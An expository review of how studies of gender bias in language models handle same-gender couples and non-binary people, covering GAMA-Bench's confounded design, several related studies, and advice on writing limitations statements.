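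| Model | Man wrongs man | Man wrongs woman | Woman wrongs man | Woman wrongs woman | a | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 14% | 23% | 13% | 21% | 2 | −8 |
| Qwen-32B | 20% | 30% | 20% | 29% | 1 | −9 |
| Llama-70B | 7% | 11% | 6% | 10% | 1 | −4 |
| DeepSeek (distilled 32B version) | 3% | 6% | 2% | 5% | 1 | −3 |

("Wrongs" is shorthand, since the models usually found that the narrator had done nothing wrong.)

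In mixed-gender couples, GPT-5 mini blamed men 10 points more often than women. Because Sharma and colleagues also tested same-gender couples, their results show that about 8 of those points come from the other person's gender. Without the same-gender couples, they could have reported the gap as harshness towards men. The published rates are rounded to whole points, so each estimate could be off by almost a point, but in every model the effect of the other person's gender (p) is clearly larger than the effect of the judged person's own gender (a).

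The researchers' own statistical model shows the same pattern. Making the narrator a woman lowered the odds of blame by between 9% and 52%, while making the other person a woman multiplied them by between 2.7 and 9.2. The interaction between the two people's genders was small and never statistically significant.

The algebra shows whose gender matters but not why, and "protectiveness" may not be the right word for this. When asked to rate the other person, the models rated women as more vulnerable than men in the same situation, but also as more reasonable and less responsible for the conflict. A model might therefore blame the narrator more because it treats a woman as having the better case.

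These results make it more likely that the partner's gender explains much of the gap in GAMA-Bench, but they do not prove it, because the models are different and the Reddit conflicts include quarrels with siblings, friends and parents. Swapping one person's gender in a romantic post also changes whether the couple is same-gender, so Sharma and colleagues repeated their analysis without the romantic posts and those with an unclear relationship. The effect of the other person's gender became weaker but remained significant in all four models. This was a sensible check on their main result, but it does not show whether the effect holds for couples.

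The small interaction is not much reassurance about same-gender couples either. At most 39% of the posts were romantic, so a five-point interaction among couples would appear as at most two points in the full set. Someone studying couples would need to calculate all four rates for the romantic posts alone.

In one of the study's examples, a man refuses to move near his partner's university because he doubts that the degree will justify the rent and debt. All four models' verdicts were in his favor when the partner was a boyfriend, but three were against him when the partner was a girlfriend. The difference could come from a tendency to favor women or from a different standard for male couples. Testing the same post with a woman as the narrator would help separate these explanations. If the verdicts were also harsher on her for refusing a girlfriend than a boyfriend, a tendency to favor women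 would be the better explanation.

Evidence from scenarios that don't involve couples also suggests that the victim's gender can matter on its own. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* tested ten models on whether it would be acceptable to abuse or torture someone to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. The prompts varied whether the victim was a woman or a man and did not mention who would do it. On a scale where 7 means "strongly agree", GPT-5.5 averaged 1.04 for abusing a woman and 6.10 for abusing a man. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 7 every time for torturing either of them and for abusing a man, but averaged 1.48 for abusing a woman. The effect is not universal, since three other models gave the same answer in all conditions. A model could also have assumed a male abuser whenever the victim was a woman, a milder form of the ambiguity in GAMA-Bench.

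### Why swapping every gendered word is not enough

Swapping every gendered word in a text seems thorough, but it can never turn a different-gender couple into a same-gender one. If the two partners have different genders before the swap, they both change and still have different genders afterwards:

- man with girlfriend ↔ woman with boyfriend
- man with boyfriend ↔ woman with girlfriend

A full swap changes the gender of both partners, so different-gender couples stay different-gender and same-gender couples stay same-gender. A dataset that starts with only different-gender couples therefore ends with only different-gender couples. Adding a swapped copy of every text to such a training set balances the number of men and women but adds no same-gender couples.

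To cover all four combinations, researchers have to change one person's gender at a time. This is easy with GAMA-Bench's templates, which already have a separate placeholder for the partner. The program that generates "I am a woman" and "my boyfriend" could also generate "I am a woman" and "my girlfriend".

Same-gender pairs are harder to study in third-person text because both people may share a pronoun. "She told him that he was wrong" is clear, but "She told her that she was wrong" could mean that either woman was wrong. If a model does worse on the second sentence, the cause may be the ambiguous pronouns rather than prejudice. Using names solves this problem, and so does a first-person narrator, because "I" and "she" stay distinct whatever the narrator's gender.

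Even a study that changes one person's gender at a time can keep the type of couple in the background constant. Sharma and colleagues told GPT-4o to change the gender of any partner outside the conflict whenever the narrator's gender changed. A man who quarrels with his sister and has a wife therefore becomes a woman with a husband. This is good experimental control, but a reader who sees a difference cannot be sure that the change from wife to husband did not contribute to it. The researchers also told the model to move a pregnancy to the woman in the couple if the pregnant character became a man. That rule avoids stories that many readers would find confusing, but it relies on the assumption that no man is ever pregnant.

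Adding same-gender couples need not cost any precision. Suppose that researchers can afford 1,200 prompts. They could write 600 for each of two couples and compare them, or 300 for each of four. With four, they can estimate the narrator's effect twice, once with women as partners and once with men, and average the two:

average effect of the narrator = [(man, woman) − (woman, woman) + (man, man) − (woman, man)] / 2

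Each bracketed pair lists the narrator first and stands for a rate of blame. This average uses all 1,200 prompts. If about 78% of replies give full blame, its standard error is roughly 2.4 points, the same as for the simple gap between two groups of 600. The researchers can use the same prompts to estimate the partner's effect and the difference between same-gender and different-gender couples. The four rates do not cover couples with a non-binary partner. To include them, researchers would need the other five of the nine combinations described earlier for the imagined study of relationship advice.

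### Asking which partner is right

An earlier study of couples did include same-gender pairs. Levy, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Gender Bias in Decision-Making with Large Language Models*, wrote 29 short disagreements between a married couple about subjects such as childcare, money and sex. They drew the two names from lists of ten women's, ten men's and ten gender-neutral names, which gave nine types of pairing. They then asked thirteen models to decide which partner was right.

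Each answer scores −1 if the model sides with the first person named and +1 if it sides with the second. S(a,b) is the average score when the first name comes from group a and the second from group b. The bias score is:

B(a,b) = S(b,a) − S(a,b)

It runs from −2 to 2, and a positive score means that the model favours group a. (In this formula, a and b are groups of names and have nothing to do with the a in the blame equation.)

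The subtraction corrects for the tendency of some models to favour whichever name comes first or second. Suppose a model scores 0.3 when both partners are women, with every pair of names tested in both orders. The partners' genders don't differ, so the model must lean towards the second person. Suppose it then scores 0.5 for a man followed by a woman and 0.1 for a woman followed by a man. Compared with the baseline of 0.3, both scores show a preference for the woman, even though 0.1 on its own looks like a slight preference for the man. The bias score is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, and the lean towards the second name cancels out.

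All thirteen models favoured women over men. Adding a quarter of the bias score to 50% gives the share of decisions in which a model sided with the first group. GPT-4o scored 0.386 for women against men, so it sided with the woman about 60% of the time. The share ranged from about 55% for Llama 2 70B, the least biased model, to about 82% for OpenAI's text-davinci-002, the most biased. All of these models are now old, and some refused to choose until the researchers rephrased the question. One rephrasing offered an imaginary prize of a million dollars for the right answer.

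Same-gender pairs also helped to separate a partner's gender from their role. In 16 of the disagreements, the first person takes the husband's traditional role. In one, this person insists that the other stay at home with the children, and in another, they come home drunk and want sex. Most models sided with the second person more often in these scenarios than in the 13 without traditional roles, regardless of the names used. If every couple had been a husband and a wife, this could have looked like favouritism towards wives. Levy and colleagues interpret it as a rejection of traditional stereotypes. A simpler explanation is that the models sided with the person who was in the right, such as someone who does not want sex with a drunk spouse.

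When two men disagree, the forced choice makes the model side with one of them, so the test cannot show whether models judge couples of men more harshly than other couples. A test that rates each narrator's blame separately, as GAMA-Bench does, could show this if it included the missing pairs.

The researchers took the neutral names, which include Robin, Charlie, Moss and Onyx, from a magazine's list of non-binary names. These names can't stand in for non-binary people, because many men and women are called Robin or Charlie and many non-binary people have other names. A marriage between Robin and Charlie could be a same-gender couple, a different-gender couple or neither.

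Models may not treat the neutral names as neutral. When the researchers asked ten of the models to label each name male or female, nine labelled at least six of the ten neutral names male, while GPT-4o did so for only three. The models favoured women's names over neutral names and neutral names over men's, which could simply mean that they treated some neutral names as women's and the rest as men's. But Llama 3 labelled nine of the ten neutral names male and still favoured neutral names over men's about 61% of the time, so it may have been responding to something else, such as how unusual "Onyx" is. The study never tells a model that anyone is non-binary, so these results only show how models respond to the names.

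### Recognising a couple in the first place

Some systems fail same-gender couples earlier, by not recognising them as couples. In *On the Influence of Gender and Race in Romantic Relationship Prediction*, Sancheti, An and Rudinger (2024) gave three small language models from 2023 film conversations between two characters and asked what relationship the characters had. They then replaced the names and asked again. For the gender comparison, they used 271 conversations, all originally between a man and a woman, with no words such as "sir" or "father" that reveal a speaker's gender.

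The main measure was recall, the share of romantic conversations that a model identified as romantic. Recall was highest when one name was a man's and the other a woman's, lower for two women's names, and lowest for two men's. Only the names differed between versions of a conversation, so they must have caused the gap. For the smaller Llama 2 model, precision, the share of "romantic" answers that were correct, stayed between 78% and 84%. Its "romantic" answers were therefore about equally accurate for all pairings, but it missed more romances between people with same-gender names.

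The researchers considered whether models might associate women's names with romance. When they replaced one name with "X", recall was higher if the remaining name was a woman's. This association could explain why recall was lowest for two men, but if it were the full explanation, recall would have been highest for two women, and it was not. The researchers needed results from both kinds of same-gender couple to show this.

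Sancheti and colleagues also swapped both names, so that the man's lines went to a woman and the woman's to a man, and recall barely changed. They used this to show that the models' errors did not come just from giving a woman a man's way of speaking. But a full swap is a weak test on its own, since the researchers would have found almost no bias even though the same model was missing romances between two men.

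How well the test works depends on whether a model encodes the gender a name suggests. A simple classifier using the smaller Llama 2's internal representations identified the gender associated with white Americans' names 99.9% of the time. For Asian names, it was right 53% of the time, no better than always guessing the more common answer. The gap between pairs of women's names and different-gender pairs was correspondingly smaller for Asian names, which supports the view that the names' gender caused the gap. A small gap for a group of names should therefore not count as evidence of fairness, because the model may not have encoded their gender.

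The larger Llama 2 and the Mistral model did poorly whatever the names, recognising only 30% and 20% of the romantic conversations when "X" and "Y" replaced both names. The dialogues also came from different-gender couples, so the experiment could not test how models classify real conversations between same-gender partners. Sancheti and colleagues give the example of an advertiser that uses such a model to find married couples on social media and offer them cheap home loans. The advertiser would miss some same-gender couples, which would be an allocative harm as well as a representational one.

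Translation is an even clearer case of a test that needs same-gender couples. In Spanish, "la abogada besó a su esposa" means a female lawyer kissed her wife. The word "su" can mean "his" or "her", so a translator into English has to choose, and the correct choice depends on the lawyer's gender. In *Whose wife is it anyway?*, Stewart and Mihalcea (2024) wrote up to 3,000 sentences like this in each of French, Italian and Spanish. They ran the sentences through Google, Amazon and Microsoft's translation services and checked whether the English pronoun matched the subject of the sentence.

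Amazon's service did best, choosing the right pronoun in 100% of the sentences about different-gender couples and 51% of those about same-gender couples. A typical error would be "the lawyer kissed his wife", which turns two married women into a husband and wife.

A system could get the perfect score by choosing the pronoun from the last word alone, writing "his" before "wife" and "her" before "husband" whatever the lawyer's gender. It would get every different-gender couple right and every same-gender couple wrong, so a test without same-gender couples cannot distinguish it from a system that interprets the sentence correctly. Amazon's 51% suggests that its service behaved as if it used only the last word in about half of the cases.

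Across the services, pronouns for same-gender couples were correct in 66% of sentences about athletes but only 15% of those about judges. The services were worst at describing same-gender marriages. After adjusting for the other factors, the odds of a correct pronoun in sentences with "husband" or "wife" were about a twentieth of the odds in sentences with "fiancé" or "fiancée".

These figures describe translation services from about 2023 and don't show how well current ones translate. Stewart and Mihalcea also measured only grammatical gender, and some women lawyers call themselves "el abogado", the masculine form. The design is still useful because anyone can run the same sentences through a new system in an afternoon. That may be worth doing, because the chatbots that Kotek and colleagues tested in 2025 still made mistakes about husbands and wives when rewriting English texts.

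### The couples that models invent

A study in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* tested how much the opening words of a love story about a nurse change the couple a model writes about. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote 201 stories in each of five conditions. In one, it received only the request for a story. In the other four, the researchers supplied the opening "At the altar, the nurse and", either alone or followed by "his partner", "her partner" or "their partner". Three other language models judged the nurse's gender and the type of couple, and the table gives their average judgments.

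| Opening supplied | Nurse is a man | Nurse is a woman | Different-sex couple | Same-sex couple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 73% | 99% | 0% |
| "At the altar, the nurse and" | 2% | 92% | 95% | 3% |
| … "his partner" | 87% | 12% | 68% | 20% |
| … "her partner" | 1% | 99% | 99% | 1% |
| … "their partner" | 4% | 79% | 90% | 1% |

After "her partner", the model almost always wrote about a man. A study that used only "his partner" would have suggested that the model writes about same-sex couples fairly often, while one that used only "her partner" would have found hardly any. "Their partner" did not produce non-binary nurses, which the paper attributes to the model reading "their" as plural.

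In some stories, the model did not write the nurse as a man even though the opening used "his partner". One begins with a nurse and his partner at the altar, then describes "her 6 AM shift" and a man called Marcus who watches a tired Sarah, now the nurse, sleep. The default pairing of a female nurse with a man was strong enough to override the opening.

However, models do not always default to heterosexual people. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when prompts explicitly mentioned sexual orientation, models gave people minority orientations more often than real-world statistics would suggest. When prompts did not specify an ethnicity, Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced 46% homosexual and 54% bisexual people, which would leave no heterosexual people. The two studies used different models and tasks, but they suggest that mentioning orientation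 can push a model from one unrealistic extreme to the other. Findings about a model's "default" couple should therefore always include the exact prompt.

These defaults also affect studies of blame. A researcher might try to fix the problem in GAMA-Bench by writing "my partner" in place of "my girlfriend" and "my boyfriend". But if the model assumes a different-gender partner 95% of the time, and there is no interaction, the gap between male and female narrators becomes:

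(m + a + 0.05p) − (m + 0.95p) = a − 0.9p

Leaving the partner's gender out of the prompt is hardly better than a − p, because the model supplies a gender and the researcher cannot see which. Stating both partners' genders in every prompt, in all combinations, avoids this problem. Prompts with "my partner" are still useful as a separate condition, because many people write that way and the replies may show which gender the model assumed.

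## Leaving groups out and stating the limits

Researchers can have good reasons to study only women and men, or only couples made up of a woman and a man. The research question may concern only those groups, or including others may put people at risk. Either reason can justify the omission even when a more inclusive method exists. The data may also contain nobody else, the method may be unable to handle more groups, or the cost may be too high, but these reasons justify the omission only while nobody has a workable alternative.

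### When exclusion is defensible

A study of whether a hiring tool scores women's résumés below men's needs only women and men, because a third group would not help answer the question. This is a sound reason to leave other groups out if the researchers count trans women as women and trans men as men, and report the result as one about women and men. Devinney and colleagues single out a 2021 study of Wikipedia article titles, in which Falenska and Çetinoğlu explain exactly why they cover two genders and return repeatedly to the question of non-binary people.

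A narrow question, such as how a chatbot divides housework between husbands and wives, can also justify studying only those couples. But if researchers attribute a result to one partner's gender, they need to include same-gender couples to separate that effect from the effect of the other partner's gender.

The risk of exposing people can grow as methods improve. Devinney and colleagues warn that being visible and countable in data can both benefit and endanger minorities. The language models that Sancheti and colleagues tested often missed romances between characters with same-gender names. Better software would let an advertiser include married gay couples in an offer, but it could also help someone search private messages for couples who have told nobody. Sancheti and colleagues want anyone who uses such software to inform the people it may affect, and to keep its predictions confidential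 unless those people agree to share them.

This risk can justify leaving real people out of a dataset or a published table, especially if members of the group advise it. It does not apply to invented people, so researchers who decide not to label forum users as gay can still test the same software on dialogues between two men that they write themselves.

A dataset may contain no non-binary people because there were none or because nobody recorded them. Official US employment figures have only two gender categories, regardless of how workers identify. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* therefore could not compare the non-binary workers in a model's output with real employment data. Researchers can still count how often a model writes about non-binary workers, because that count requires only the model's output.

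Sancheti and colleagues also had a gap in their film data, where none of the 254 romantic dialogues was between two women or two men. By changing the characters' names, they could still test part of their question. Missing data is a better excuse for leaving groups out when researchers study fixed material, such as 19th-century newspapers, than when they write the test sentences themselves.

Researchers usually adapt a method when it fails for the groups they care most about. *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models* (2025), a survey of bias research across languages, describes a problem that Steinborn and colleagues encountered in Finnish, which has one third-person pronoun, "hän", for everyone. "He was timid" and "She was timid" become the same sentence in Finnish, so there is nothing to compare. Researchers can keep Finnish in the study by comparing sentences that use its words for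 "woman" and "man" instead. They could put the same effort into adapting methods that cannot handle singular "they".

For some tasks, tests that include pronouns other than "he" and "she" already exist. In 2021 Hansson and colleagues published a Swedish test about occupations that includes the neutral pronoun "hen", and the index by Shan and colleagues covers eleven sets of English pronouns. Researchers who test a chatbot's use of pronouns can therefore no longer claim that there is no method for including more than "he" and "she".

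Some techniques still give researchers a valid reason to leave out gender-neutral pronouns. *GKnow* traces which parts of small language models produce gendered words. This is hard to do for gender-neutral pronouns because those models rarely produce them. In a study of how well models serve their users, though, the rarity of those pronouns would be a result worth reporting.

The extra work is a weak excuse for leaving groups out of tests that use written prompts. Levy and colleagues needed only 580 prompts for each of their nine types of name pairing, combining 29 disagreements with 20 pairs of names. A larger follow-up with 80 disagreements needed 1,600 per type. Adding couples of two women and couples of two men to GAMA-Bench would take fewer than 2,600 extra prompts per model, since it has 1,298 scenarios and only some involve couples.

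Costs matter more when a study needs people to read the answers or take part in a survey. A survey can require tens of thousands of respondents to give a precise estimate for a small group. A tight budget can force a study to use a small sample, but its title still should not claim to cover everyone.

### How papers have admitted the omission

In the first round of their audit, Devinney and colleagues found that about a fifth of the papers acknowledged that gender is not binary but used a binary method anyway. In the second round, about a third did. Most of these acknowledgements were a sentence or two long, often in a footnote or the limitations section.

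Some limitations statements give readers almost no information. The 2019 review by Sun and colleagues recommends that researchers consider non-binary genders "in future work". *Exploring Gender Bias Beyond Occupational Titles* (2025) treats gender "in a strictly binary manner" and calls this an oversimplification in its ethics statement, but gives no reason for it. Devinney and colleagues prefer a specific commitment, such as Kiritchenko and Mohammad's 2018 plan to add genders including "agender" and "androgyne". That plan also lists "trans" as a gender to add, although trans women and trans men are already women and men. A specific plan is more useful than a general mention of future work, but it still doesn't explain how the omission affects the present results.

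Dayanık and Padó wrote that their decision to use binary gender was not a rejection of non-binary gender, a disclaimer that Devinney and colleagues reject. Even if it is accurate, the disclaimer describes Dayanık and Padó's attitude, while a reader deciding whether to use the software needs to know whom the results cover.

*Exploring Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of German, attributes its use of two gender categories to "current methodological constraints" but doesn't name any in its ethics statement. Three years earlier, Devinney and colleagues had warned that citing unspecified technical limits can suggest that the researchers never tried. Mewes and colleagues have since tested neopronouns in German, so researchers who still cite such constraints should say which ones remain.

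Chang and McKeown were much more specific in 2019, explaining that their method relied on "she" and "he", that they could not easily add singular "they", and that their data had too few examples of "ze" and other non-binary pronouns. These are separate obstacles. A better method might handle "they", but "ze" would need more text. The passage would be even more useful if it gave the number of examples they found.

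Sancheti and colleagues limit their conclusion because their data contain no romantic dialogues between same-gender partners, who may talk differently from a man and a woman. They conclude that the models are biased in cases where same-gender partners behave much like different-gender ones.

The limitations section of GAMA-Bench, by Si and colleagues, is less helpful. It calls the "binary gender-mirror design" useful for "isolating actor gender" and adds that the design "does not cover all possible gender identities or social settings". It does not mention same-gender couples, so a reader could think that only non-binary people are missing. The design also does not isolate the actor's gender in scenarios about couples, because the partner's gender changes along with the narrator's.

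### What a statement should contain

A useful limitations statement has six parts:

1. **Who is missing.** Non-binary people and same-gender couples are different omissions, and a phrase such as "all possible gender identities" obscures both.
2. **The specific reason.** "The employment figures count only women and men" is a reason that readers can check.
3. **What the researchers tried.** If they searched for missing cases, they should give the number they found.
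4. **Which conclusions do not extend to the missing group.** Readers should not have to work this out from the methods.
5. **Whether the omission could distort the results for everyone else.**
6. **What it would take to include the group.** This could be a new dataset, or just a few more prompts.

The table applies these six parts to the passages above and to the limitations section of *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*. It covers only this text, and the papers may give more detail elsewhere.

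| Passage | Who | Reason | Attempts | Conclusions | Distortion | Requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Dayanık and Padó | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| *Exploring Gender Bias in Large Language Models* | Yes | Vague | No | No | No | No |
| Chang and McKeown | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias* | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
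| Sancheti and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| Si and colleagues | Vague | Yes | No | No | No | No |

Leaving a group out can distort the results for the groups that remain. Researchers most often overlook this problem, perhaps because they think an omission affects only the people left out. Suppose a chatbot writes 100 stories about plumbers, of whom 10 are women, 60 are men and 30 have no stated gender. If the researchers drop those 30 stories, women make up 14% of the plumbers. The figure should be 10% if readers would picture all 30 as men, and 40% if they would picture them all as women.

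A study of couples can be distorted in another way, as GAMA-Bench was, when one partner's gender always reveals the other's. In both cases, the omission matters even to a reader interested only in women and men.

A statement of a study's limits does not have to include the researchers' identities. Devinney and colleagues encourage researchers to think about how their backgrounds affect what they notice, but advise against expecting them to publish these reflections, because doing so can be dangerous for members of minorities.

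### Matching the title and the claims

A good statement of limits at the end of a paper cannot make up for a broader claim in the abstract, which more people will read. Si and colleagues report "a consistent male-disadvantaging asymmetry" in their abstract, and in their introduction they describe pairs of prompts that "differ only in actor gender". For the scenarios about couples, an accurate abstract would name both partners' genders.

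The same applies to the title, the captions and the name of a measure. People will quote a "gender fairness score" without the explanation that it compares only "he" and "she". Researchers who publish a dataset should also describe its scope in the files that come with it, because people who download it may never read the paper.

### Two model statements

The first model statement is for an imaginary study that compares a chatbot's stories with official employment figures. All its numbers are invented.

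> We compare the balance of women and men in 3,000 chatbot-written stories about 15 jobs with official US employment figures. Those figures cover only women and men, so we cannot tell whether the chatbot mentions non-binary workers more or less often than they occur in these jobs. We searched all the stories and found six about non-binary workers and 234 that gave no gender. We leave these 240 stories out of the main results and describe them in Appendix B. Women made up 41% of the remaining workers. Counting every worker of unstated gender as a man would lower this to 38%, and counting them all as women would raise it to 46%. Our conclusions do not extend to non-binary workers, and six stories are too few to show how the chatbot portrays them. Comparing the stories with the workforce would require official data on non-binary workers. Studying how the chatbot portrays them would require only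 prompts that ask for such stories, which we did not use.

The last sentence could reasonably lead reviewers to ask why the paper does not use those prompts. Running them may be easier than defending their omission.

The second statement rewrites the limitation in GAMA-Bench for its scenarios about couples.

> Every couple in the intimate track is a man and a woman, so the track leaves out same-gender couples and couples with a non-binary partner. The prompts do not give anyone's sexual orientation. We used only two mirrored versions of each scenario to keep the comparison controlled, although our templates allow other pairings. Models blamed men who wronged their girlfriends more often than women who wronged their boyfriends. The partner's gender changes whenever the narrator's does, so either could have caused this gap. The results do not show that models are harsher on men in relationships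 generally, or how they judge two women or two men. To include same-gender couples, researchers would need to add versions of each scenario with a woman and her girlfriend and with a man and his boyfriend, then run the models again. Couples with a non-binary partner would also need new wording.

The final sentence is there because a reader could easily take "a man and a woman" to mean "two heterosexual people".

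### Questions for reviewers

Reviewers can use these questions to check whether a paper's omissions are justified and whether its claims fit its data:

- Do the title and abstract name the groups that the study compared?
- Could the authors have included the missing group by changing a template or adding prompts?
- If they say that the data contain too few cases, how did they search and how many did they find?
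- What happened to people or texts that fitted neither category?
- In a study of couples, does the partner's gender change whenever the first person's does?
- If the authors cite a risk to people, does it apply to their data, and did they consult anyone from the group?
- Do any conclusions about "users", "people" or "couples" rest only on women and men, or only on different-gender couples?

When an answer is unsatisfactory, a reviewer can ask for less than a new experiment. For a small study of women and men, a narrower title may be enough. But even with a narrower title, GAMA-Bench could not keep its claim about men in relationships without data on same-gender couples.

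### What the venues require

The Workshop on Gender Bias in NLP has asked authors for a "bias statement" since 2020. *How to Write a Bias Statement* (Hardmeier, Costa-jussà and colleagues, 2021) asks authors to explain which system behaviours are harmful, how, and to whom, and to consider which injustices their definition of bias might overlook. It gives a bad example that says only that biased word vectors can lead to biased systems and "contribute to social injustice". One of its good examples explains that coreference systems with fixed, binary gender labels erase or exclude non-binary and transgender people.

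A paper can have a good bias statement without identifying the people it leaves out. The longest example bias statement from Hardmeier and colleagues comes from a study of how word vectors link jobs with men and women. It explains why such stereotypes are harmful, but does not mention non-binary people or give a reason for using two genders. Papers also need a limitations statement, because a bias statement may cover only the harm a study was designed to find.

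GeBNLP's 2025 call for papers (*Workshop on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*) said each paper should include a bias statement. The first call for the 2026 workshop (Basta, 2026, *Call for Papers*) does not mention one, but encourages authors to "go beyond binary gender definitions".

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs many of the field's main conferences, has broader rules. Its central reviewing service, ACL Rolling Review, requires a section called "Limitations" at the end of every paper and rejects papers that lack one without reviewing them. The section was optional until the December 2023 round of submissions. It does not count towards the page limit, so authors have room to be specific. They may not use it to introduce new results, so a count of missing cases belongs in the main paper or an appendix, with a reference in the limitations section.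 A separate section on ethics remains optional.

Authors must also complete a checklist on responsible research. Several of its questions apply to studies of gender and couples:

| What ACL Rolling Review asks about | How it applies |
|---|---|
| The scope of the claims and the definition of bias | Authors should explain if "gender bias" means only a difference between "he" and "she" |
| Whether the research could exclude certain groups | Authors should name the groups they left out; the checklist refers them to the paper by Dev and colleagues |
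| The terms of use of the data | Some websites forbid researchers to infer users' gender or sexual orientation |
| The demographic groups in a dataset | Authors should mention if every couple is a man and a woman |
| Whether people reported their own characteristics or researchers inferred them | Authors should justify guessing gender from names, and explain their choice of categories |

Authors can answer "no" to a question if they give a reason. The service may reject a paper if its answers are misleading or repeatedly omit relevant information or reasons. It also tells reviewers not to penalise honesty about limitations. That protects an author who admits having no data on same-gender couples, but reviewers can still object if the author draws conclusions about all couples.

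Readers of accepted papers can now see the answers too. ACL Rolling Review said in its call for papers that the ACL's 2025 conference would resume publishing them. According to its *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025), EMNLP would also publish them from that year, as would later ACL conferences. The checklist has no question specifically about non-binary people or same-gender couples, so authors can still answer the question about exclusion in general terms.

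### Whether the statements change research

Almost all papers now include a limitations section. *What Limits Us?* (2026) examined 16,067 papers published at the ACL and EMNLP conferences between 2020 and 2025. The researchers checked papers from EMNLP 2022 onwards by hand and found only 95 without the section, 50 of which discussed their limitations elsewhere.

*LimGen* (2024) examined the limitations sections of 60 papers and found that many of the stated limitations were really plans for future work. The sections ranged from about a sentence to long paragraphs. But in more than half of the papers, the stated limitation was hard to work out from the rest of the text, which suggests that even imperfect sections often give readers information they would otherwise miss. The sample was small and covered NLP papers in general, so it may not reflect how authors write about gender.

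Some evidence suggests that awareness of the problem has grown faster than action. Between the two rounds of the audit by Devinney and colleagues, the share of papers that acknowledged the problem but kept a binary method rose from about 20% to about 33%. The share that both considered and measured more than two genders rose from 1 in 126 (under 1%) to 4 in 50 (8%). Since both shares rose, acknowledging the problem did not obviously replace acting on it. But the audit ended in 2021, before limitations sections became compulsory, and it did not follow individual authors over time.

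More recent figures also show that binary methods remain common. Of the 106 studies reviewed in *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models*, 72 represented only men and women, 18 considered non-binary people and eight considered transgender people. That 68% share is lower than the 82% in the second round of the earlier audit, but the two surveys covered different languages and counted different things, so the gap is not good evidence of progress.

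Some recent papers acknowledge that leaving groups out does harm, but do it anyway. *GKnow* acknowledges that its choice contributes to the erasure of non-binary identities, and *Exploring Gender Bias in Large Language Models* acknowledges contributing to their exclusion from research and society. Acknowledging the harm is better than not mentioning it, but the acknowledgement will take no effort and change nothing if it becomes a standard sentence that authors copy from one paper to the next.

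The best examples come from the workshop that requires a bias statement. Falenska and Çetinoğlu presented their study there in 2021. Ramesh and colleagues, who also presented there that year, wrote detailed statements about bias and gender and tried to extend existing measures beyond masculine and feminine, but they only partly succeeded because many of the measures were binary. These papers show that authors can take the requirement seriously, but people who submit to a workshop on gender bias probably care more about the subject than most.

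The reviewers' knowledge may have improved the papers more than the requirement itself did. Hardmeier and colleagues report that several authors received useful suggestions and references from the reviewers with backgrounds in the humanities and social sciences. However, this is the organisers' own account, and they had no comparison group.

Timing probably matters too, because an author who first considers missing groups when submitting a paper can change the wording but has little time to collect more data. Devinney and colleagues recommend defining gender at the start and checking the data against that definition throughout the work, which is how they noticed the lack of non-binary people in their own news data. ACL Rolling Review also urges authors to read its checklist early.

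A direct test would compare both the methods and the statements in gender bias papers from before and after the limitations section became compulsory. Researchers could also check how many authors who promised to include non-binary people in future work did so. The published checklists should make both studies easier.
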